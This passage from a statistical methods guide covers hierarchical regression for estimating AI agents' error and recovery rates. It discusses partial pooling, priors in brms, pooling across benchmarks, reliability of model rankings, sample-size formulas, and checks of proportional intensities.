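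Partial pooling often changes estimates for whole models little. Kimi K2.5 had 165 recoveries in Duan and colleagues' data, so the weight on its own data would be 0.96. Pooling matters much more when the analyst splits those recoveries by task, error type or scaffold.

The weight formula fails at zero recoveries, where 1/d is infinite and the length of exposure no longer affects the weight. A full regression avoids this by using the Poisson likelihood, which differs between 0 recoveries in 4 steps and 0 in 40.

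### A hierarchical regression for both transitions

A hierarchical regression applies partial pooling to models, scaffolds and tasks at the same time. It keeps the additive equations for λ and μ but treats most of their effects as random:

log λ = a + β·x + b(model) + b(scaffold) + b(task) + g(model, scaffold)

log μ = a′ + β′·x′ + b′(model) + b′(scaffold) + b′(task) + g′(model, scaffold)

Here x contains covariates with ordinary coefficients, such as the tools and the task type, and x′ also includes the type of error. Each family of random effects has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, such as τ′(scaffold) for b′(scaffold). The Poisson likelihood is the same as before, applied to the rows for errors and recoveries. Success and failure can have equations of the same form, and data from several benchmarks would add benchmark effects.

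The interaction g′ can now have a value for every pair of model and scaffold, even a pair with only two recoveries. With so few recoveries, the estimated interaction stays close to zero, so the pair's predicted rate is close to what the model and scaffold effects imply on their own. If many pairs consistently deviate from what those effects imply, the estimated spread of the interaction grows and the regression shrinks each pair's estimate less.

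The interaction also makes scaffold effects harder to estimate. Bulut simulated pass/fail leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, where the scaffold effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds. The estimated scaffold effects correlated 0.82 with the true ones when the interaction's standard deviation was also 0.3, but 0.57 when it was 1.0. Recovery data are sparser than pass/fail data, so estimates from them would probably be worse.

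Task effects are worth including even if the analyst isn't interested in individual tasks. Dokme and colleagues found at least one working fix for each of 57 errors, but 12 of these errors went uncorrected by every model in every run. If one agent happens to face more of these hard errors than another, a regression without task effects would attribute the resulting difference in recovery rates to the agent. When several agents restart from the same error, the analyst can give each error its own effect.

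Partial pooling assumes that, given the covariates, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. If newer models recover faster, a regression without release date would shrink a new model's estimate too far down. A plausible covariate may still be useless. Model size, for example, didn't predict which of Dokme and colleagues' open-weight models recovered best. With repair guidance, Gemma-4-31B completed more recoveries than the much larger Qwen3-235B in every environment.

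Bad data in one cell can affect the estimates in all the others. Two of Bulut's leaderboard runs had broken files, one of which marked every task as failed. Leaving both in raised the estimated variance of the interaction from 0.29 to 1.67, which would have weakened shrinkage for every other pair. A logging fault that left a cell with no recoveries would have the same effect in a recovery regression.

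### Using errors to estimate recoveries

So far, the two equations have nothing in common, and an analyst could fit them separately. They become linked if each model's pair of effects, b(model) and b′(model), comes from a joint normal distribution with standard deviations τ and τ′ and correlation ρ. If models that rarely err also tend to recover quickly, ρ is negative. A model's error rate then helps to predict its recovery rate:

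expected b′ = ρ · (τ′/τ) · b, with remaining variance τ′²(1 − ρ²).

Suppose both spreads are 0.4 and ρ is −0.7. A model that makes errors at half the average rate has b = −0.69, so its expected b′ is 0.49. Without any data on that model's recoveries, the regression predicts that it recovers 1.6 times as fast as the average model, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 2.8.

Without the correlation, the variance of b′ is 0.16, the same as that of a log rate estimated from 6.25 recoveries. With it, the remaining variance is 0.082, which corresponds to 12.25 recoveries. Knowing a model's error rate exactly therefore gives as much information about b′ as observing 6 more recoveries. If ρ were only −0.3, it would give as much as 0.6 recoveries. The correlation can help a lot with a newly released model but hardly matters for one with 200 recorded recoveries.

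Using the correlation can also mislead. Suppose the same model has 5 recoveries, which occurred at the average rate. Its estimated ratio to the average would be 1.0 without the correlation, but it is 1.4 with it, because the error data outweigh the recoveries. The same could have happened with Kimi K2.5, which made fewer errors per run than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but recovered from a smaller share of them. Its 165 recoveries would easily correct a prediction that carries as much weight as 6 recoveries. But if Duan and colleagues had labelled only ten of its runs, with about 5 recoveries, the prediction would have outweighed them.

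A negative correlation between error and recovery rates is plausible if both reflect general ability, but the correlation could be positive for two reasons. A model that avoids the easy errors is left with hard ones, which lowers its recovery rate too. Mislabelled steps also add false errors and false recoveries together, so models with noisier labels appear to make more errors and recover more often.

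The data rarely settle the question, because the precision of the estimate of ρ depends on the number of models, not the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models. Even if an analyst knew all seven pairs of effects exactly and their correlation was −0.7, the 95% interval for ρ would run from −0.95 to 0.11. With three models, the usual formula for the interval gives no finite answer.

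Pass rates would be less informative about recovery. In Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 17 of 38 unaided runs and GPT-6.1-sol passed 18, but Qwen corrected none of the errors and GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9.

### When there are only two or three scaffolds

Zhao and colleagues had only three scaffolds, and many benchmarks have two, so there is very little information about how much scaffolds vary. Even if the analyst knew each scaffold's effect exactly, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation across scaffolds would run from 0.5 to 6.3 times the standard deviation of the three observed effects. The interval would be 0.4 to 32 times with two scaffolds, and 0.7 to 1.7 times with 13.

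*Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows the effect on real pass/fail data covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It estimates almost the same spread for models (0.78) and scaffolds (0.79), but the 95% interval is much wider for scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74) than for models (0.52 to 1.07). There are fewer scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate their effects from the benchmark's.

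The prior on the spread therefore matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* used the default in brms, a general Bayesian regression package for R. That default is the positive half of a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. Its median is 1.9, and with a spread that large, a scaffold one standard deviation above average would multiply a transition intensity by 6.8. That seems far too much for recovery rates. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 is more sensible, since its median of 0.34 corresponds to a factor of 1.4 and spreads above 0.98 have only a 5% probability.

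The table shows how much the choice of prior matters for three scaffolds with 30 recoveries each, whose recovery rates are 0.74, 1 and 1.35 times a common value. The results under each prior are approximate.

| | Half-Student-t, scale 2.5 | Half-normal, scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the spread τ′ | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 95th percentile of τ′ | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Ratio of fastest to slowest scaffold (1.82 unpooled) | 1.56 | 1.45 |

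The choice of prior modestly affects the comparison of the three tested scaffolds but heavily affects a forecast for an untested one. At the 95th percentile, a scaffold one standard deviation above average would recover 7.4 times as fast as the average under the first prior and 2.1 times as fast under the second.

With two or three scaffolds, it is usually better to give each one an ordinary coefficient with a mild prior, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, than to estimate a spread across scaffolds. Models, tasks and the interaction can still have random effects. Treating scaffolds this way rules out forecasts for new ones, but three scaffolds could hardly support such a forecast.

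Methods that plug in a single best estimate of the spread are risky here because they ignore its uncertainty. In Bulut's simulations with six scaffolds, 95% intervals for untested pairs contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time. In his core set of leaderboard runs, which covered ten scaffolds, scaffolds accounted for an estimated 14% of the variation, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

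### Ready-made alternatives

Several published methods shrink the coefficients of multi-state regressions, and the main difference between them is what they shrink towards.

*The R package ebmstate for disease progression analysis* (Costa and Gerstung, 2022) extends the Cox-type model by giving each group of coefficients a normal prior. The user chooses the groups, and the software estimates each prior's mean and variance from the data. An analyst could put all the models' recovery coefficients in one group and the scaffolds' in another. Ebmstate then shrinks each coefficient towards its group's mean, much like random effects. But it treats coefficients as independent given the group's mean and variance, so it can't account for any tendency of models with low error rates to recover faster.

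In simulated data sets of 100 patients, standard Cox regression gave infinite or missing estimates for between a quarter and nearly all of the larger models. Ebmstate failed at most 5% of the time. Its estimates were already much better than standard Cox regression's with one covariate for every ten patients. With one covariate for every two patients, they were only slightly better than ignoring the covariates, so shrinkage does not make up for having almost no data. Ebmstate also has a fast method for calculating the chance of being in each state, but it doesn't work when runs can return to an earlier state, as agent runs do when the agent recovers.

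Costa and Gerstung also describe two packages, penMSM and gamboostMSM, that set weak covariate effects to zero and pull each covariate's effects on different transitions towards each other. Pulling the effects together could be a poor default for agents, because a good scaffold should lower the error rate and raise the recovery rate, so its two coefficients should have opposite signs.

Wu and Sarkar (2024), in *BMRMM*, instead cluster the levels of each covariate that have the same effect. For example, three scaffolds might fall into two clusters. Each individual also has its own transition probabilities, which the package mixes with those for the cluster. Wu and Sarkar developed the method for the songs of mice with and without a mutation that affects vocal communication. For agents, the states would be working and error, and the individual could be the task.

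BMRMM uses the same clusters whatever state the run is in. If two scaffolds have similar error rates, the model can put them in one cluster because error data are plentiful, and they then share a recovery rate too, apart from the individual effects. This is another way for error data to inform recovery estimates, but it would hide the effect of a scaffold that changes only recovery. The covariates must also stay constant within a sequence, so the type of error can't be one of them.

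*Reduced-rank regression* restricts the whole table of coefficients, which has one row per covariate and one column per transition. At rank one, each model has a single score, and each transition has a slope that turns this score into an effect on the log rate. Eleven models need 10 contrasts per transition, so errors and recoveries together need 20 coefficients. Rank one reduces these to 11 free parameters, but it makes the models' error and recovery effects proportional, which is equivalent to assuming that ρ is 1 or −1. Kimi's results suggest that this assumption is too strict.

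*Seemingly Unrelated Multi-State processes* (Cremaschi, Argiento and colleagues, 2021) models several processes at once, such as a mother's depression, anxiety and sleep quality. People in the same cluster share one set of log transition rates, and each cluster's set is drawn from a joint normal distribution. Rates within one process can always be correlated, while a graph estimated from the data determines which processes are linked.

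An analyst could use this approach to treat tool errors and planning errors as two processes, each with its own error and recovery rates, and ask whether agents that recover well from one also recover well from the other. A single recovery rate can't answer that question, but this analysis needs many agents. The method also assumes that each process starts from its long-run distribution over states, which would have to change because agents start in the working state.

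For numerical covariates with curved effects, such as context length, *Nonparametric Learning of Covariate-Based Markov Jump Processes Using RKHS Techniques* (Han, Ganguly and Mitra, 2025) replaces the linear term in the log rate with a flexible function. The prior pushes most of the function's coefficients towards zero and lets a few stay large. But the number of coefficients grows with the number of runs, and the method finds only their most probable values, without intervals, so it seems a poor fit when recoveries are rare.

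A hierarchical regression in a general Bayesian package is the better choice for most agent studies. It handles returns to the working state and correlated effects, and the analyst can change each assumption separately.

### Fitting the regression in brms

The data are the rows for errors and recoveries, stacked in one table with a column for the type of transition. If the rates are constant within a run, the analyst can add up the events and exposure of all rows that have the same run, transition and covariates. This leaves the estimates unchanged and makes the fit faster. With three scaffolds, the formula in brms is

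```
events ~ 0 + transition + transition:scaffold + transition:task_type
  + offset(log(steps))
  + (0 + transition | model)
  + (0 + transition | task)
  + (0 + transition | model:scaffold)
```

with a Poisson distribution for the events. The "0 + transition" at the start gives errors and recoveries separate baselines. The term "(0 + transition | model)" gives every model an error effect and a recovery effect, and estimates their correlation. Error type needs indicator columns that are zero in all the rows for errors, since it can affect only recovery. For the discrete-time version, the analyst keeps single-step rows, drops the offset and replaces the Poisson distribution with a Bernoulli distribution and complementary log-log link.

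These priors are a reasonable start:

| Parameter | Prior | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Log baseline rates | Normal(−2, 1.5) | Rates between 0.007 and 2.6 per step |
| Scaffold and task-type coefficients | Normal(0, 0.5) | Ratios between 0.38 and 2.7 |
| Spreads of the random effects | Half-normal(0.5) | Median of 0.34 |
| Correlation of the two effects | LKJ(2) | 1.5% chance of being beyond ±0.9 |

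The ranges for rates and ratios contain 95% of the prior. LKJ is a standard family of priors for correlation matrices. With two transitions, LKJ(2) has a density proportional to 1 − ρ², which mildly favours correlations near zero. Simulating some rates before fitting helps check the priors. The priors are too wide if many simulated agents recover from every error in one step, or from none in a thousand.

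*Agent Evaluation Reliability* fitted a regression with six families of random effects to each benchmark, using four chains of 2,000 iterations, in about 6.5 minutes on a laptop. The joint fit to all 29,923 runs, with ten families and longer chains, took 5.5 hours. Raising the sampler's target acceptance rate to 0.95 is a sensible precaution, because sparse groups can prevent the sampler from exploring small values of the spread properly. The package warns about this by reporting divergent transitions.

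To compare two models' recovery rates, the analyst takes the difference between their log rates in each posterior draw, exponentiates it to get a ratio, and reports the median and 95% interval of the ratios. This interval accounts for uncertainty in both models' rates and in the spread across models. If the regression includes an interaction between model and scaffold, the analyst has to compare the models on a specific scaffold or average over the scaffolds tested.

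Repeating the fit with the scale of the spread priors halved and then doubled shows which conclusions depend on that scale. Fitting the model without the correlation, by writing "||" instead of "|" in the brms model term, shows how much the recovery estimates rely on the error data. If a model's recovery ranking changes when the correlation is removed, the original ranking came from its errors, and only labelling more of its recoveries can confirm it.

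## Pooling across benchmarks and choosing which runs to add

Labelling is expensive, so an analyst with too few recoveries in one benchmark may want to add data from others. Web, coding and customer-service benchmarks can share one regression if their steps are comparable, their labels mean the same thing, and a model's effects in all three plausibly come from one distribution. Existing datasets rarely meet all these conditions, but the regression can account for some of the differences.

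### What the benchmarks must have in common

A step is a mouse or keyboard action in the computer tasks of Duan and colleagues, and a turn that may chain several shell commands in the coding runs of Zhao and colleagues. The median recovery took two steps on the computer tasks, three on the web tasks and five in successful coding runs, but because the definition of a step varies, these medians don't show where agents recovered fastest.

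Differences in step length between benchmarks don't distort comparisons between models if they are the same for every model. If every coding step covers as much work as three web steps, the coding benchmark's rates per step are three times as high, but a separate baseline for each benchmark absorbs that factor and the ratios between models stay the same. But if one model runs five commands in each coding step and the others run one, that model will seem more error-prone than the others only in the coding benchmark, and a baseline can't correct for this.

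Labels differ across benchmarks even more than steps do. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, detects errors by searching tool outputs for keywords. It gives credit for recovery whenever the agent's next call has new arguments or uses a different tool, whether or not the change works.

Suppose an agent has to rebook a flight. It enters the date in a wrong format and gets an error message, then tries another wrong format and gets a second one. It switches to a different tool, which accepts the request but books the wrong day, and the run fails. Four labelling rules would give roughly these counts:

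| Labelling rule | Errors | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues: every error, with repeated attempts as one | 2 | 1 |
| *ReflectPO*: every erroneous step | 3 | 2 |
| *LiveClawBench*: keywords and changed calls | 2 | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues: one decisive error per failed run | 1 | 0 |

The share of errors recovered ranges from 0% to 100% for the same run. In real data, the judge model in *ReflectPO* found errors in 96% of Qwen3-8B's customer-service runs, while Duan and colleagues found them in 58% of their computer and web runs. The higher rate in *ReflectPO* could come from a weaker model, harder tasks or a stricter judge, and the two datasets have no runs in common that would help separate these explanations.

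A labelling rule can also change the ratio between two models' error rates. Suppose model X makes 0.04 errors per step that trigger an error message and 0.01 that don't, while model Y makes 0.02 and 0.03. Both make 0.05 errors per step, but a keyword search that detects only the errors with messages would give X twice Y's error rate.

Even with perfect labels, a model that recovers well on one benchmark may not do so on another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy et al.) compares how nine benchmarks rank models by pass rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.42 between a web benchmark and a coding benchmark, 0.32 between the web benchmark and a customer-service benchmark, and 0.02 between the coding and customer-service benchmarks. Recovery rates may behave differently from pass rates, but a pooled regression shouldn't assume that a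 model has the same effect on every benchmark.

### Separate baselines and benchmark-by-model effects

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they pool patients from several trials. In *Individual patient data meta-analysis of survival data using Poisson regression models*, Crowther, Riley and colleagues (2012) combined ten trials of drugs for high blood pressure. They compared four versions of the same Poisson regression with a log-exposure offset that works for agent runs. With agents, benchmarks take the place of trials, and the difference between two agents takes the place of the treatment effect.

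| | Same effect in every benchmark | Effect varies between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines differ by a constant factor | Version A | Version C |
| Each benchmark has its own baseline curve | Version B | Version D |

Plotting the recovery rate against the age of the error, with one curve per benchmark, helps to choose between the rows. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives an example from seven trials of patients who had stopped treatment for blood clots. In every trial, the risk of another clot peaked just under a year after treatment ended, but the peak's height differed. The analysts therefore let the baselines differ by a constant factor. Agent benchmarks are more likely to need separate curves, because a difference in step length stretches the time axis as well as changing the height.

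Fitting a separate curve for each benchmark takes a lot of data. If a benchmark has no recoveries at some ages, one remedy, from Crowther and colleagues, is to merge neighbouring intervals. *A frequentist one-step model for a simple network meta-analysis of time-to-event data* describes a baseline that needs less data, with one smooth curve for all trials and a random shift for each.

With many models, version D becomes

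log μ = a(benchmark, age) + b(model) + h(benchmark, model) + …

The remaining terms are the scaffold, task and error-type effects from the earlier regression. The term b is the part of a model's effect that is shared across benchmarks, and h is the *benchmark-by-model effect*, the part specific to one benchmark. If their standard deviations are τ_b and τ_h, the correlation between a model's total effects in two benchmarks is τ_b²/(τ_b² + τ_h²). With τ_b = 0.4, the correlation is 0.8 when τ_h = 0.2 and 0.2 when τ_h = 0.8. Recoveries in the web benchmark affect the coding estimates a great deal when the correlation is 0.8, but hardly at all when it is 0.2.

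The regression can estimate both spreads only if some models ran in several benchmarks. Even then, three benchmarks provide little information about τ_h. In simulations with 5, 10 or 30 trials, Crowther and colleagues found that standard maximum-likelihood fits tended to underestimate how much the treatment effect varied between trials, and that a Bayesian fit did better. For agents, underestimating τ_h would make the regression rely too heavily on data from other benchmarks.

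The spread also limits how precisely an analyst can predict the result on a new benchmark. The simulated treatment reduced the event rate by 33% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between trials on the log scale. In a single trial, the reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 55%.

For a comparison of two agents, Crowther and colleagues' coding of −0.5 and 0.5 is better than 0 and 1, because with 0 and 1 the random effect would add variation between benchmarks only to the agent coded 1.

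### Relabelling a sample and leaving one benchmark out

To check the labels, an analyst can relabel a sample of runs from each benchmark under one rule. Duan and colleagues' rule is a reasonable choice because they have used it on both desktop and web tasks.

Suppose the relabelling finds 100 errors for each of two models, and the benchmark's original labels include 60 of each model's errors. The original labels then miss the same share for both models, and the baseline absorbs the difference. If they include 80 of one model's errors and 40 of the other's, the analyst should relabel the whole benchmark or leave it out. A sample of this size can detect only large distortions, because even when the original labels include 60 of 100 errors for each model, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two shares runs from 0.80 to 1.25. The sample should also include steps that the original labels mark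 as errors but the common rule does not.

Analysts can test the pooling by leaving out one benchmark at a time. They refit the regression on the remaining benchmarks, predict the ratios between models' rates on the omitted benchmark, and compare them with the observed ratios. Predicting the rates themselves is much harder because the regression has no baseline for the omitted benchmark.

Ge and colleagues tried the harder version with pass/fail results from four coding benchmarks, training on three and predicting the fourth. They estimated the difficulty of new tasks from the tasks' features. Their predictions ranked a random success above a random failure 70% of the time on SWE-bench Pro and 74% on GSO, a benchmark of performance optimisation. A regression fitted to all four benchmarks scored 91% on both. Adding separate model and scaffold abilities predicted the results of new pairs well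 on familiar tasks, so most of the shortfall probably comes from misjudging the difficulty of new tasks.

### A hierarchical regression on 30,000 runs

Hardy and colleagues fitted the closest existing example of a pooled regression, using 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The runs cover 9 benchmarks, 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning effort counted as a separate model. The outcome is whether the run passed.

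Each task belongs to a single benchmark, so task effects are *nested* within benchmarks. Models and scaffolds can appear in several benchmarks, so their effects are *crossed* with benchmarks. The log odds of passing are the sum of an intercept and ten random effects:

- benchmark, task, model and scaffold;
- benchmark × model, benchmark × scaffold and model × scaffold;
- benchmark × model × scaffold;
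- task × model and task × scaffold.

The design is sparse but connected. Nine models ran on every benchmark. One general-purpose scaffold ran on eight of the nine benchmarks, and a second shared scaffold links the ninth to the rest.

Hardy and colleagues used the estimated variances to calculate *reliability*, the share of the variation in models' measured scores that comes from lasting differences between them. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks would reproduce the ranking, and 0 means that the ranking is noise. For n_B benchmarks, n_T tasks in each and n_S scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

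R = V_M / [V_M + V_BM/n_B + V_MS/n_S + V_BMS/(n_B·n_S) + V_TM/(n_B·n_T) + V_e/(n_B·n_T·n_S)].

Each V is the square of an estimated standard deviation:

| Term | Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_M | Lasting differences between models | 0.78 | 0.61 | Nothing; this is the signal |
| V_BM | Models suit some benchmarks better | 0.52 | 0.27 | More benchmarks |
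| V_MS | Models suit some scaffolds better | 0.36 | 0.13 | More scaffolds |
| V_BMS | Models suit a scaffold better on some benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.30 | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
| V_TM | Models suit some tasks better | 0.88 | 0.77 | More tasks |
| V_e | Remaining noise in a single pass or fail | 1.81 | 3.29 | More runs on new tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks |

The largest estimated spreads, between benchmarks (2.45) and between tasks (2.41), aren't in the formula. A hard task lowers every model's score, so it doesn't change the ranking if all the models attempt it. The same goes for a scaffold that helps every model equally. Both would matter if the goal were an absolute score, for example to check whether a model passes a safety threshold.

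Putting the variances into the formula shows what each kind of expansion achieves:

| Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 1 | 450 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 50 | 1 | 450 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 900 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 25 | 2 | 450 | 0.83 |

Spreading the same 450 tasks over nine benchmarks raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues' full Bayesian calculation gives almost the same increase, from 0.44 to 0.75. Doubling the number of tasks after that has no visible effect because the two task terms are already very small.

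Using a second scaffold for half of the runs seems to help more, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval for the standard deviation √V_MS is wide, from 0.05 to 0.61. Across that range, with the other variances held fixed, the reliability of nine benchmarks with one scaffold falls from 0.89 to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each benchmark. The reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.15 on a web benchmark to 0.84 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by only 0.005 on the web benchmark and by 0.10 on the customer-service benchmark, the largest gain on any benchmark.

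Rankings of whole agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, were far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. In these rankings, differences between scaffolds and between pairs count as signal, and only the task terms and the remaining noise count as error. So a leaderboard can be a good guide to which agent to deploy even if it doesn't reliably show which model is better in general.

The pooled model effects also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the bootstrap intervals for the difference clearly excluded zero.

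Pooling can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

### From pass rates to transition counts

None of these numbers apply directly to error or recovery rates, which can differ even when pass rates are equal. The variances would have to come from a regression on transitions.

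A recovery regression predicts the count of recoveries over a given number of error steps, and its effects act on the log rate. For this regression, the formula keeps the same structure, but its last term, V_e/(n_B·n_T·n_S), becomes approximately 1/d, the sampling variance of a log rate estimated from d recoveries, where d is the model's total over all its runs. The formula for error rates has the same form, with its own variances and a larger d, so a dataset may rank models reliably on errors but poorly on recoveries.

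Suppose models' log recovery rates have a standard deviation of 0.4, the benchmark-by-model effect 0.25 and the model-by-scaffold effect 0.2, and the other interactions are negligible. With one benchmark and one scaffold, 30 recoveries per model give a reliability of 0.54. Collecting 300 recoveries per model raises it to 0.60, while spreading the original 30 over three benchmarks raises it to 0.63. These standard deviations are assumed, but the example shows that spreading recoveries over several benchmarks can improve reliability more than collecting many more from one.

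Transition counts may also add information where pass rates provide little. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, every model passed fewer than 10% of the tasks, so nearly all runs failed. Those failed runs could still differ widely in how many errors the agents made and corrected.

### How many recoveries a comparison needs

In a comparison of two agents with d recoveries each, the standard error of the log rate ratio, √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂), becomes √(2/d). To detect a ratio θ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, log θ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for d gives

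d = 2 · 2.80² / (log θ)² = 15.7 / (log θ)².

| True ratio of recovery rates | Recoveries per agent | Errors per agent, if half end in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 315 | 631 |
| 1.5 | 95 | 191 |
| 2 | 33 | 65 |
| 3 | 13 | 26 |

This is a version of Schoenfeld's formula, which medical researchers use to plan trials. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies it to a heart-failure trial with an expected hazard ratio of about 0.85. The trial needs 1,156 events in total for 80% power. An engineer who expects a new retry rule to change the recovery rate by 15% would need a similar number of recoveries.

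The number of participants matters little by itself, as a real trial shows. Tai, Wee and Machin (2011), in *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, analysed 221 cancer patients on two treatments. The cancer first came back near its original site in 10 patients on one treatment and 9 on the other. The hazard ratio was 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 2.07. The formula gives the same interval from the two counts.

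To turn recoveries into errors, Tai and colleagues' approach is to divide by the probability of seeing the event of interest before a competing event or the end of observation. For an agent with constant rates and w steps left after each error, that probability is

μ/(μ+δ) · [1 − exp(−(μ+δ)w)].

Agent A from the earlier example recovers from half of its errors if it has no step limit, so it needs 191 errors to produce 95 recoveries. With 20 steps left after each error, it recovers from only 43% and needs 221 errors. The required number of runs varies more between agents. Without a step limit, A needs about 286 runs, while B, which errs more often and recovers from more of its errors, needs only 72.

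Duan and colleagues tested three models on computer tasks. If the recoveries are independent, there were enough of them to detect a ratio of 1.5 between any two models' recovery rates, but not a ratio of 1.25.

Recoveries from the same task probably aren't independent, since errors are easier to fix in some tasks than in others. A common correction multiplies the required number of recoveries by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of recoveries per task and ρ is the correlation between recoveries from the same task. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and each agent needs 172 recoveries instead of 95. The correction is smaller if both agents attempt the same tasks and the regression includes task effects, because task difficulty then cancels out.

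For this reason, repeating the same tasks has limited value. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent recoveries per task approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, that limit is five, so an agent that repeats 15 tasks can't produce the equivalent of more than 75 independent recoveries, however many times it runs them.

### What to add next

Labelling more existing runs is usually the cheapest way to add recoveries. Duan and colleagues took their web runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Hardy and colleagues also analysed, and labelling its other runs would not require rerunning any agents. Starting with the agent that has fewer recoveries improves precision more. If one agent has 200 recoveries and the other 50, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.158. Adding 50 recoveries for the first agent lowers it only to 0.155, while adding 50 for the second lowers it to 0.122.

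Adding new tasks is best when the comparison is within one benchmark and a few tasks supply most of the recoveries. Tasks on which agents often err give more recoveries per run. But choosing only those tasks changes the mix of errors, so the analyst has to weight the results to restore the original mix.

More scaffolds help when the question is about models in general. Most scaffolds in Hardy and colleagues' data ran on a single benchmark, so running one of them on a second benchmark is often better than adding a new scaffold. More scaffolds don't help if the only question is which of two finished agents to deploy.

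A new benchmark is worth adding if the conclusion has to hold beyond the existing benchmarks, but it should share models and scaffolds with them and separate strong models from weak ones. When Hardy and colleagues left out each benchmark in turn, removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability most. In further analysis, the drop came mainly from one scaffold, CORE Agent, which separated models especially well on that benchmark, although it ran on no other.

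A pilot can quantify these choices. The analyst labels a few dozen runs from each benchmark under a common rule, fits the hierarchical regression and puts the estimated variances into the reliability formula. Repeating the calculation for each posterior draw shows whether the preferred expansion stays the same across the plausible variances. If it changes, the safest choice is to add runs that link existing models, scaffolds and benchmarks, because they also make the variances easier to estimate.

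## Checking whether the fitted model can be trusted

Adding runs narrows the intervals around the intensity ratios but doesn't correct wrong assumptions in the model. Most violations show up in the data, for example as ratios that drift with the step number or error counts that vary more from run to run than the model predicts. However, one symptom can have several causes. Drifting ratios, the easiest problem to spot, often come from differences in task difficulty that the regression leaves out.

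### Ratios that change with the step number

The simplest check of the proportional-intensities assumption is to cut the runs into bands of steps and estimate the ratio in each. Suppose a new scaffold makes the agent write a plan first, and the plan helps for a while:

| | Old scaffold (errors / working steps) | New scaffold (errors / working steps) | Intensity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–20 | 40 / 1,000 | 20 / 1,000 | 0.50 |
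| After step 20 | 40 / 1,000 | 48 / 1,000 | 1.20 |
| All steps | 80 / 2,000 | 68 / 2,000 | 0.85 |

The late ratio is 2.4 times the early one, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.7. The scaffold seems to make little difference only when the two bands are combined, where the ratio has a 95% interval of 0.62 to 1.17. The remedy is to give the scaffold a separate coefficient in each band and report both ratios. A single ratio would depend on how long these runs lasted, so it wouldn't apply to longer tasks.

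For Cox-type models, the usual check for a constant ratio uses *Schoenfeld residuals*. Each event produces one residual per covariate, which is the covariate's value for the run that had the event minus its average over all runs that could have had it at that moment, weighted by their fitted intensities. If the ratio is constant, the residuals show no trend over time. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) applies this check to a score of ovarian cancer patients' general condition at diagnosis. The test rejects a constant ratio (p = 0.009), and the smoothed residuals show that the score predicts death early on but not after the first year. *Gone with the Record* (2022) describes a graphical version, which plots one group's cumulative intensity against another's and gives a straight line if the ratio is constant.

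*Time-To-Inconsistency*, whose drift measures failed this test, kept their ratios as rough averages and based its main conclusions on models that don't assume proportionality.

Another option is to restart the analysis at a later time, using only the subjects still at risk. In the cancer data, the hazard ratio for tumours over 5 cm was 2.69 from diagnosis and 5.54 among patients who had survived two years, but the interval widened from 1.2–6.2 to 1.7–18.4 because fewer events remained. Late steps of agent runs also have few events. The remaining subjects are also a selected group, and that selection can itself change the ratio.

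### Hidden differences in task difficulty

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. Agent C has an error rate of 0.02 per step on the easy tasks and 0.20 on the hard ones. Agent D has twice the error rate on both, 0.04 and 0.40. Neither agent's rates change during a run. The analyst doesn't know which tasks are hard and calculates the average error rate among runs that are still free of error:

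| After step | Hard tasks' share of C's remaining runs | Hard tasks' share of D's remaining runs | C's average rate | D's average rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.110 | 0.220 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 0.072 | 0.091 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 14% | 3% | 0.046 | 0.050 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 1.62 |

After 10 steps, the chance that a run has had no error is exp(−0.2) = 0.819 for C on an easy task and exp(−2) = 0.135 on a hard one. C's average rate is therefore

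(0.02 × 0.819 + 0.20 × 0.135) / (0.819 + 0.135) = 0.046.

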